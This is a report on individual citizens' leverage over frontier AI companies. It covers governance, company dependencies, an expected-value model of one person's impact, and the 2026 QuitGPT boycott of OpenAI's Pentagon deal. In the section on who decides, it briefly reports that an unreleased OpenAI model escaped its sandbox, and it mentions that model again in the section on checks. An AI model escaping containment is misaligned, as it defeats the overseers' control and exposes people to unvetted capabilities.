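# How much leverage individual citizens have over frontier AI development

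## Who decides how frontier AI is built

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and the work of building it. "General-purpose" means one model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Most people meet frontier models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A model that counted as frontier AI two years ago may look ordinary today.

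California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A good AI chip, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need just under four months. The statute puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts about five to eight of these, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Very few companies therefore train frontier models themselves, and the thousands of others that sell AI products mostly rent the underlying models.

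### Who makes the decisions

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (use by customers). Somebody has to decide whether to start or continue a training run, whether to let staff rely on the resulting model, and whether to release it, to whom and on what terms.

A company's leadership makes the decisions about training, and outsiders usually learn of them afterwards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where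 developers share models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in a risk framework OpenAI wrote for itself.

Decisions about releases are better documented. When OpenAI announced its first risk framework in late 2023, chief executive Sam Altman and his leadership team made release decisions, which the board could reverse, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, staff test a model before deployment, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company holds the model back if the remaining risk is above the level OpenAI has set as acceptable. A committee of directors at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group, oversees safety and security practice across the company. Zico Kolter chairs it, and in September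 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. At Google and Meta, the frontier teams belong to much larger businesses, and the teams' leaders answer to the leaders of the parent company.

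The companies also choose their customers and write the terms of use. California requires a developer to publish any general restrictions on use alongside each new frontier model, but the developer decides what those restrictions are.

### What the companies depend on

None of these people can build a model without help, which gives outsiders a way to influence development. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) lists ways to influence an AI company and who could use each one. The list took a day to compile and does not rate the levers, but it is a reasonable guide to what the companies need. Most of those needs fall under seven inputs: capital, chips and power, skilled staff, data, customers, legal permission and public tolerance.

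Ordinary people have the least influence over frontier AI as a source of capital. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to accounts reported by the journalist Ed Zitron, verified by the Financial Times, and relayed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors. Revenue thus covered less than two-fifths of OpenAI's costs, and the company needed outside money for the rest. Investors on that scale can attach conditions, which somebody with ten shares cannot do. For example, Wehner notes that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made an investment in OpenAI conditional on a change to the company's structure.

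Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and Wehner puts their market share above 90%. Cloud firms rent out data centres full of these chips. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to one such firm, Microsoft. Ordinary people don't supply chips, but data centres also need land and electricity, which come from particular places that have planning boards and residents who pay power bills.

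Skilled staff are scarce. Wehner counted about 6,600 positions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together in 2025, so very few members of the public supply this labor. Nearly everybody supplies data, because models learn from text and images that people have put online. The public provided much of this data years ago without being asked. Firms such as Reddit hold the rights to large stores of it, and others, such as Scale AI, collect and label more.

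Ordinary people also make up a good part of AI companies' customers. OpenAI announced in December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one user in twelve (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The subscriber total includes both individuals and business seats, and the company has not published the split. The February figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* were more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million business users, so individuals are probably still the large majority by headcount, though their share of revenue may well be smaller.

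Losing a large share of its customers would seriously hurt Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company is bound to its computing contracts, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion of commitments equals about twelve years of sales, though this is not a forecast, since sales had grown 45% in a single quarter.

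AI companies have mostly had legal permission by default, so its role is easy to overlook. Brookings notes that before the California law, governance rested largely on voluntary commitments. The law mainly requires disclosure. Companies must publish a safety plan, issue a report with each new model, and notify the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. They do not need the state's approval to start a training run, but the legislators whom voters elect could require more.

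Public tolerance is the vaguest of the seven and works mostly through the others, since people who dislike AI can vote, turn up at planning meetings or make the job awkward for a friend who works on it. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, nearly half of them strongly, while about a quarter were in favour, according to 杨, in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*. Investors had been asking Anthropic's finance chief how a slowdown in data-centre building would affect the company. Anthropic then disclosed a list of risks to them that includes the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies write such lists partly for legal protection, so an entry is evidence that the lawyers thought of a danger but only weak evidence that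 it is likely.

### Four things a citizen might want to change

"A say over AI" can mean influence over the pace of development, safety practice, permitted uses, or government rules. A person's leverage, meaning the expected change in how AI is built or used that results from one person's act, may be decent for one of these and close to zero for another, so they need to be considered separately.

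Pace is how fast the companies train and release stronger models. It is probably the hardest of the four to change from outside, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down alone. In his reading, the company will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, but its other proposals for pacing the frontier have to apply across the industry. He also took Anthropic to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. OpenAI's pause in August is evidence that a company can slow down, but the reasons OpenAI gave were a security incident and a model's hacking ability, which its own staff were better placed to judge than the public.

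Safety practice covers how a company tests, contains and monitors its models. A company can improve this without waiting for the others, and sometimes its managers already agree with the critics in principle. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. (A demand like that is also, in a small way, a demand about pace, since paperwork that can stop a run will sometimes delay one.)

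Rules on permitted uses determine what customers may do with a finished model, such as whether an army may use it to pick targets. A concession to people seeking a change in these rules can be as small as one clause in a contract. The people best placed to win one are those who negotiate contracts, while an individual subscriber can only accept the terms or decline them. Wehner suggests that firms that channel a lot of demand to an AI company could make strong requests of it, and that governments could attach safety conditions to defence work.

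Government rules bind every company in a jurisdiction, so no company there has to fear that a local rival will ignore them. These rules take a long time to adopt, and their text can change a good deal in the process.

### Exit, voice and five people

The usual vocabulary for what a dissatisfied person can do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how the managers of a firm or any other organisation find out that its performance is slipping. Some customers stop buying or some members leave, which Hirschman called exit. Others stay and complain to the managers, to whoever the managers answer to, or to anyone who will listen, which he called voice. Managers can see exit in the sales figures but have to guess the reason for it. People who complain give their reasons, but complaining takes more effort than leaving, and managers can ignore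 complaints more easily when nobody can leave.

The two can also interfere with each other. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had moved their goods to the road, and public money covered the railway's losses.

Hirschman's scheme needs some adjusting for AI. He mostly had in mind lapses that managers would want to fix, whereas a critic of an AI company may object to what its managers consider success. Exit is also never complete. Someone who cancels ChatGPT still lives in a world that has it, just as parents in Hirschman's example who move a child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools.

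Five people, each with a hold on a different input, have these options:

| Person | What they supply | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subscriber | Revenue, and often data | Cancel or switch | Complain, or give a reason on leaving |
| A resident near a planned data centre | Local consent to the use of land and power | Move away | Speak at a hearing, sign a petition |
| A voter | Backing for the people who make the rules | Desert a party | Vote, write to a representative |
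| A company engineer | Scarce skills | Resign, or refuse the job | Object internally, organise with colleagues |
| A small shareholder | A sliver of capital | Sell | Vote the shares, question the board |

Some of these options are mainly theoretical. Few people, for example, will sell a house to get away from a data centre. Voice has a small official channel in California, where developers must publish a way for anyone to contact them and the state must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. One person can also hold several of the five roles, such as an engineer who votes and owns shares.

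People who want AI built faster have the same options. A subscriber can switch to whichever company releases new models soonest, and a resident can speak for the data centre at the hearing. Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). The drafters of the California law had already cut it back "to address opposition concerns", according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

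## How to estimate what one person's act changes

Each of those five people holds something that an AI company or a government needs, but how much one of them changes by withholding it, or by speaking up, has to be estimated. The steps come in a fixed order. The person names the outcome they want, traces the chain from the act to that outcome, estimates the chance that the act is pivotal, multiplies by the size of the change, subtracts whatever other people cancel, adds signalling effects and compares the total with the cost. In symbols, an act is worth its cost when

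$$p \times V \times (1 - o) + s > c$$

The left-hand side is the person's leverage, valued in the same unit as the cost. Money is the most convenient unit, though hours would also work.

Suppose a subscriber wants an AI company to change one clause in its terms of use and is thinking of cancelling. With invented figures, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Meaning | Subscriber's figure |
|---|---|---|
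| p | Chance of being pivotal, meaning that without this act the total would fall short of some threshold | 1 in 2 million |
| V | Value of the change to everyone it affects | To be worked out |
| o | Offset, the share of the effect that others cancel by filling the gap | One half |
| s | Signalling, the effect that comes through what other people learn or do | Zero at first |
| c | Cost to the person who acts | $50 of lost convenience |

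### The outcome and the chain

An outcome should be specific enough that someone can later check whether it happened, such as "the company drops this clause by June" rather than "safer AI." The choice of outcome also affects the estimate. A customer's cancellation might have some effect on a clause but almost none on the pace of training, which investors largely fund.

The chain is everything that has to happen between the act and its effect. The cancellation has to show up in the company's figures. Managers have to connect it to the clause, even though the customer might just as well have left over the price or a rival's better model. They then have to decide that losing customers is worse than losing whatever the clause earns them, and the new clause has to change what people do with the model. If each of these four links holds half the time, the whole chain has about a 6% chance of holding.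 A weak link lowers p if it comes before the company's decision and V if it comes after.

### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose the company will change the clause if a million subscribers cancel. One person's cancellation then changes the outcome only if exactly 999,999 others cancel. If 400,000 others cancel, one more is not enough, and if 1.3 million do, the company will change the clause anyway.

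So p is the probability that a sensible forecast gives to that one number. If you graph the probability of each possible total, p is the height of the curve at the threshold, which statisticians call the probability density. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* applies the same reasoning to elections.

If participation could be anywhere from 0 to 2 million, with every total equally likely, each total has a 1 in 2 million chance. The chance of being pivotal, p, is therefore also 1 in 2 million, wherever in that range the threshold lies. It would be the same if the subscriber knew that exactly 300,000 others would cancel but thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 million.

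One person's act is much less likely to be decisive when the forecast is far from the threshold. If the forecast is a bell curve centred on 200,000 cancellations with a standard deviation of 100,000, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 100,000 and 300,000. A threshold of a million is eight standard deviations from the centre, and the chance that the total lands exactly there is about 1 in 20 billion billion, which is zero for practical purposes.

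Few people have good reason to be that confident in a forecast, however. Ord gives a lower bound for elections that also applies to campaigns, and its only real assumption is that the forecast has a single peak. The curve never rises past the peak, so if the threshold is there, the curve's height at the threshold is at least its average height from there to the largest possible total. If the campaign has a 1% chance of reaching a million, and 2 million is the most it could get, then p is at least 1% divided by a million, or 1 in 100 million. That is about 200 billion times the answer from the bell curve, which implies that the campaign's chance is far below 1%.

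Researchers who study voting have long made the same mistake. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, objected that the usual method assumed voters knew in advance how many people would back each candidate. Ord traces one estimate of the chance that a single vote decides a US presidential election, roughly 1 in 10^2,659, to a model of this kind.

### Size, offset, signalling and cost

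The size of the change, V, is the difference between the world with the new clause and the world as it would otherwise have been, for as long as the difference lasts. If the company was going to drop the clause in a year anyway, V covers one year.

Other people's reactions can offset part of what one person's act changes. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites an estimate that when Americans buy a million extra chickens, farms raise only about 760,000 more. The extra demand pushes up the price and other shoppers buy fewer, which offsets about 24% of the extra purchases. A cancelled AI subscription could set off similar reactions. The company might discount the service to attract new customers, or give the freed computing capacity to a business client. In the job market, this offset is called replaceability, the extent to which the next-best hire would do the same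 work.

Offset can also be complete. *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* (2023) describes cases in which an act changes nothing because a similar act would have taken its place. The philosopher Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart for thirsty men in a desert, while a machine stands ready to fill the cart to the brim whatever they pour. There o equals 1 and the first part of the formula is zero. (A reaction already included in the forecast of participation should not appear again as offset.)

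The signalling term, s, covers the effects an act has by changing other people's beliefs. If each person who cancels persuades 0.2 others on average to do the same, and those people persuade others at the same rate, one cancellation leads to 1.25 cancellations in total, including the original, and s is a quarter of the first part of the formula. Managers can also learn from an act, particularly if a departing customer gives a reason. The term can also be negative. For example, a protest that draws a dozen people may reassure the company that hardly anybody minds.

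People with similar outlooks tend to make similar choices, so a subscriber who decides to cancel gains some evidence that others like them will cancel too. This differs from signalling, because a subscriber who cancels in secret may gain that evidence without influencing anyone. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues that the evidence can still be a reason to act under evidential decision theory, which favours whichever act would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but this report defines leverage causally, so the formula leaves such evidence out.

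With an offset of one half and no signalling, the subscriber's act is worth its $50 cost if the new clause is worth at least $200 million in total to everyone it affects, or about 17 cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. With the signalling effect above, the threshold falls to $160 million. If there is only a one-in-four chance that any number of cancellations up to 2 million would change the company's decision, both thresholds quadruple.

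These calculations justify acting only for someone who counts benefits to strangers. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, does a similar calculation for elections and concedes that a wholly self-interested person would hardly ever have reason to vote. He also notes that, strictly, an act has to be better than every alternative. Someone who spends an evening organising a boycott can't spend it at a planning hearing, so an act can pass the test without being the best option.

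### Whether small contributions matter at all

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether p is ever large enough to matter, usually with chickens as the example. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) quotes Peter Singer's 1980 case for small contributions. Singer wrote that perhaps every 10,000 vegetarians mean one fewer poultry unit. A new vegetarian would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds, which Singer considers as good as sparing ten for certain.

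*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) explains the mechanism with the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be raised, or one chicken on average. Kagan separates this from cases with no trigger, such as a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to feel. Expected value can't so simply show that one act matters in those cases, because no single switch has any chance of making a perceptible difference. Most of what people want from AI companies is a decision that somebody either makes or doesn't, so the butcher is usually the better model.

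Budolfson objects that the chance may be far lower than 1 in 25. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts. But given Richard's sales history, the total will almost certainly not be exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of one purchase is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have many such buffers, since every wholesaler and shop has some slack that can absorb a lost sale.

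Kagan's answer is right when the forecast is roughly flat between one threshold and the next, and Budolfson's is right when the forecast is narrow and lies between thresholds, far from either. Which kind of forecast is more common is an empirical question.

Isaacs and colleagues make a good case that a shopper's forecast of total chicken consumption is wide. A well-informed shopper in 2022 could say that Americans would eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens that year, but not whether the total would be 9.601 or 9.602 billion. However unevenly farms respond to changes in demand, a shopper who doesn't know where the total will fall should expect one purchase to have something near the average effect. Even with a fairly tight forecast, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 million birds, they calculate that one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken to expected production.

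They also deny that waste creates a buffer, because a shop that always orders a thousand more birds than it expects to sell still changes its order when its sales change. A long, noisy supply chain reduces the effect of one purchase and of a million purchases by the same proportion. If only one message in a hundred gets from the shop to the farm, both lose 99% of their effect. A campaigner who says that the company never hears about single cancellations has therefore given a reason to doubt the whole campaign. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) also argues that the strongest arguments against acting alone count equally against acting together. The useful comparison is between the number of people needed to get through the buffer and the number who might act.

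Nefsky has argued against Kagan that a factory farm probably produces as much as its space and money allow, so when one butcher orders less, the distributor looks for another client. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she agrees with Budolfson that the chance of making a difference is often tiny, and holds that in some cases there is none. But she says an act with no such chance can still help, in the way that many people think their vote moves a candidate a little closer to office without expecting it to decide the result. On her view, people have a duty to act often enough over time, but not on any particular occasion. Her 2023 paper adds that the reasons for acting should be stronger while the outcome is still open than once it is settled. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds that she exposed serious gaps in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion is false.

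A subscriber who cancels a $20-a-month plan takes $240 a year out of OpenAI's revenue, and there is no unsold stock to absorb the loss. That is about one part in 54 million of the company's 2025 revenue. Nobody can forecast a company's revenue to within $240, so the argument from Isaacs and colleagues applies. If losing a million subscribers would lead OpenAI to spend less on training, losing one should, on average, reduce that spending by about a millionth as much. It is unclear how much less OpenAI would spend, because it relies on outside money.

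Budolfson is closer to the truth about the clause, at least when there is no campaign. Managers expect some customers to leave every month, and one more cancellation without a stated reason looks like the rest. Even a few thousand protest cancellations may go unnoticed. Once a campaign could plausibly draw more people than managers are used to losing, and nobody outside the company knows how many losses they will tolerate, the range of plausible totals includes the threshold, and something like the 1 in 2 million figure becomes reasonable. Nefsky's account would give the subscriber a reason to cancel in either case, as long as the outcome is still open. But it doesn't supply a number, so the subscriber can't use it to judge whether the same effort would do more at a public hearing.

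### Four checks before crediting pressure

Estimates of p and V rely on past cases, and a past case is useful only if the pressure caused the concession. Companies often change their policies, and the largest AI companies have critics on every side, so almost any change will follow somebody's demand for it. Four checks help show whether the demand caused the change.

Timing comes first because it is the easiest to look up. The company has to have made its decision after the pressure began, and the announcement date may not show this, since a company may announce in June what it decided in March. It also helps if nothing else that could explain the decision happened in between. A group that had called for a pause in training in July 2026 could have pointed to OpenAI's pause in August, but an unreleased model had also just escaped its sandbox.

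The next evidence to consider is the decision-maker's stated reason. OpenAI cited security reasons for the pause, which counts against crediting campaigners. In California, a legislative committee said in its analysis that the state's AI safety bill was cut back in response to opposition concerns, which is decent evidence that the bill's opponents won concessions. Stated reasons need some discounting. A company that gives in to a boycott has a motive to call the change routine so that it doesn't encourage another boycott, and a politician may credit voters with a decision that donors or colleagues drove. Stated reasons are more credible when they embarrass the decision-maker than when they flatter them.

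The most informative check is usually to compare the company under pressure with rivals that nobody was pressing. If the company drops a clause and two of those rivals drop theirs in the same quarter, the likelier cause is a new law or a change in what customers want. If the rivals keep their clauses, it is more likely that pressure was the cause. A clean comparison is hard to find because there are so few frontier companies and they watch one another. A rival may concede early to avoid becoming the next target, which would make the pressure look less effective than it was.

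The last check is whether the concession lasted. A company can suspend a policy while reporters are calling and restore it once they stop. How long the concession lasts affects V as well as credit. If campaigners expected a new rule to stand for five years and it stood for six months, they got about a tenth of what they had counted. If the company reverses the concession as soon as attention fades, that is also some evidence that attention had kept it in place.

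A case that passes two checks and fails two should get partial credit. Half credit is crude, but it is likely to be more accurate than full credit or none.

### Common errors

Campaigns tend to publish the number of people who pledged to act, but the number that belongs in the formula is how many acted because of the campaign. Suppose a million people pledge to cancel their subscriptions and 300,000 do. If a third of those would have left that quarter anyway, and half of the rest return within three months, the company's lasting loss is 100,000 subscribers, so a forecast based on the pledges would be ten times too high.

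Another error is to divide a success by the number of participants and call the result each person's effect. Kagan gives a counterexample in which five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. Equal shares credit each rescuer with five lives, which would seem to justify joining the rescue even if that meant leaving someone else to die. Yet if any one of the five had stayed away, the other four would still have saved all 25. Equal shares can also understate a person's effect. When a threshold can be reached only if everyone takes part, each participant is pivotal and deserves more credit than an equal share gives.

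People also misjudge small probabilities in both directions. Isaacs and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people often intuitively round them down to zero. Those who have learned to resist this sometimes overcorrect and assume that each person's chance of making the difference is one divided by the number of people involved, whatever they know about the threshold. Budolfson's T-shirt example is a counterexample to that assumption. If a company would only notice a million supporters, a campaign with 5,000 and no prospect of more doesn't give each of them a 1 in 5,000 chance of changing what the company does.

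Studying only famous campaigns may be the most damaging error, because it distorts every later estimate. If 10 of 200 campaigns against technology companies succeed, and 8 of the successes and 12 of the failures become famous, the success rate among famous campaigns is 40% (8 of 20), while the true rate is 5%. Researchers can avoid this error by fixing the list of campaigns before looking up the results. For example, they could take every petition, boycott and walkout aimed at a given set of companies in a given year, including those that drew forty people and a single local news story.

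## Cancelling, switching and complaining as a customer

Of the actions open to the five people, acting as a customer takes the least effort. In early 2026 a very large number of people did so at once over OpenAI's military contract, and the company changed the contract within days.

### The Pentagon dispute and the boycott

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He pointed out that a lot of surveillance is legal, because the government can buy records of people's movements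 and web browsing without a warrant. He also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the government announced the designation. Hours later Altman, who had publicly backed Anthropic's stance earlier that day, announced OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allowed use for "all lawful purposes", with some limits. One limit ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", with no mention of data the government could buy.

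The QuitGPT campaign to boycott ChatGPT had already started in January, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes. Its first complaint was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a super PAC (a political fund that can accept donations of any size) supporting Trump. The Pentagon deal gave the campaign a second grievance and far more publicity. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of the US app chart on Saturday 28 February.

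On Monday 2 March Altman told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the deal out and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had gone back to the Pentagon to rework the terms. The new wording rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially acquired data, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. A federal judge later blocked the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, according to a headline in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026).

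### How many people left

QuitGPT's published totals mix cancellations with much easier actions. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reported a claim of 1.5 million people, including anyone who had shared a boycott message or signed up on the campaign's website. Within days the claim was 2.5 million, which included pledges to stop using the app, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Many of these people had also joined before the Pentagon deal. A comment under *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* put the total above 1.2 million by about 27 February.

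In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview later published by the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, the organisers said that 4.5 million people had joined and that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 subscription cancellations. That is about one cancellation for every 22 people who joined. Psst.org had not verified the figures, and its introduction to the interview confuses pledges with cancellations by crediting the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel.

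The 200,000 figure is not absurd, though. About one in 18 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users had an individual subscription in February. If QuitGPT's 2.5 million were typical users, about 140,000 of them had a subscription to cancel.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports independent estimates from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% between Friday and Saturday, and over the next few days they averaged three times the level of the month before. But deleting an app doesn't normally cancel the subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

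ChatGPT's US daily app users fell 13% that Saturday. Some of this drop was probably due to the weekend, since users were down only 2% from the previous week. Website visits were down 17% from the previous week. Worldwide, daily app users rose 3% on the Monday, when ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

None of the later figures track the people who quit that weekend, so we can only infer from totals whether they came back. ChatGPT did not regain its share of the US market in the next two months. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put it at 38.7% of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps in March, and the report's May edition put it at 38.1% in April. Claude's share rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March and 13.1% in April. The surge in uninstalls did fade. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites*, citing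 Sensor Tower, reports that uninstalls were 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April.

The shift had causes other than the boycott. March was ChatGPT's fourth straight month of losing share, so the decline began before QuitGPT existed. Claude's paying customers grew about 75% between January and mid-May and kept growing after a spike in March, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Yet EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise to late January and February, and lists product launches and viral marketing among the causes. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements raised daily use by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

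ChatGPT also kept growing in absolute terms. It had tens of millions more paying subscribers in December than in February, and it gained many times more subscribers than it lost to the boycott.

### What the cancellations cost OpenAI

Even if all 2.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been 0.28% of its weekly users. Revenue is a better measure of what OpenAI had to lose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that the company's annualised revenue (usually a recent month's revenue times twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally, which implies a target of roughly $62.5 billion.

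| Loss | Dollars a year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One $20-a-month subscription | $240 | 1 part in 208 million |
| QuitGPT's estimate of 200,000 cancellations | $48 million | 0.1% |
| 2.5 million cancellations, had they all been $20 plans | $600 million | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's shortfall against its own target | $12.5 billion | 25% |

The shortfall equals about 52 million individual subscriptions. The report attributed it partly to the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Customers can cost an AI company a lot of money, but they seem to do so mostly because they prefer another product.

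QuitGPT's organisers put the damage much higher, at a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The figure is about 31 times the yearly revenue from 200,000 subscriptions, so the organisers may have applied an investor's valuation multiple to the lost sales.

Ordinary turnover would also have hidden much of the loss. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 41,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025. Six months later, 19.6% had stopped paying for ChatGPT. If the same rate applied to all 50 million individual subscribers, about 54,000 left on an average day, and QuitGPT's 200,000 cancellations equalled less than four days of normal departures. Turnover on this scale is the kind of buffer Budolfson described with his T-shirt printer,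 and a manager who looked only at the quarterly subscriber total might not have noticed the boycott.

### Why OpenAI amended the contract

OpenAI did notice, of course, and the four checks help to show how much of the credit belongs to its customers.

OpenAI reached the deal on Friday, the backlash filled the weekend, and the new wording appeared on Monday. This timing is consistent with the backlash having prompted the change, but it was too soon for lost revenue to have been the cause, since a cancelled subscription usually runs to the end of the month already paid for. By Monday, managers could see the app chart, the uninstalls and the reviews, including more than 5,000 one-star ratings that day.

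OpenAI's leaders could also see discontent among their own staff. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and that a research scientist wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Lawyers and policy researchers were criticising the terms in detail at the same time, so timing alone can't separate the influence of each group.

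Altman's stated reasons slightly favour the view that staff influenced him more than cancellations did. He addressed his admission to employees and later posted it on X, and it is more believable because it was embarrassing. He explained the new clause by saying that there had been "so much focus" on surveillance. He did not mention cancellations in either statement, though a chief executive would have good reason not to.

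Comparing the demands OpenAI met with those it didn't is more revealing than comparing it with rivals, because Anthropic had just lost its contract and Google signed one with the Pentagon only later. QuitGPT wanted OpenAI to refuse both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and wanted its executives to stop donating to Trump and to technology super PACs. OpenAI made changes only on surveillance, and the main one closed the gap for purchased data that Amodei had described in his statement. Pressure from customers may have made a change urgent, but people who understood the contract seem to have decided what to change.

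Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the concession lasted. When Axios reported the new wording, the two sides had not formally signed it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the wording was a significant improvement on surveillance but did nothing about autonomous weapons. Brian McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety, told the San Antonio Observer that it was a step in the right direction but that he needed to see the whole contract. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* was harsher, arguing that US governments have long stretched the meaning of "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance.

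The backlash as a whole seems to deserve about half the credit for the clause, and customers probably deserve less than half of that share. That is still a decent result for a weekend of cancelling apps, though it amounts to one clause whose effect outsiders can't observe.

### What earlier boycotts achieved

The sociologist Brayden King reached a similar view in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), which examined what made US companies concede to boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Media attention mattered a great deal, particularly when a company's reputation had already declined. On his account, boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's public image, and they can succeed without much effect on sales.

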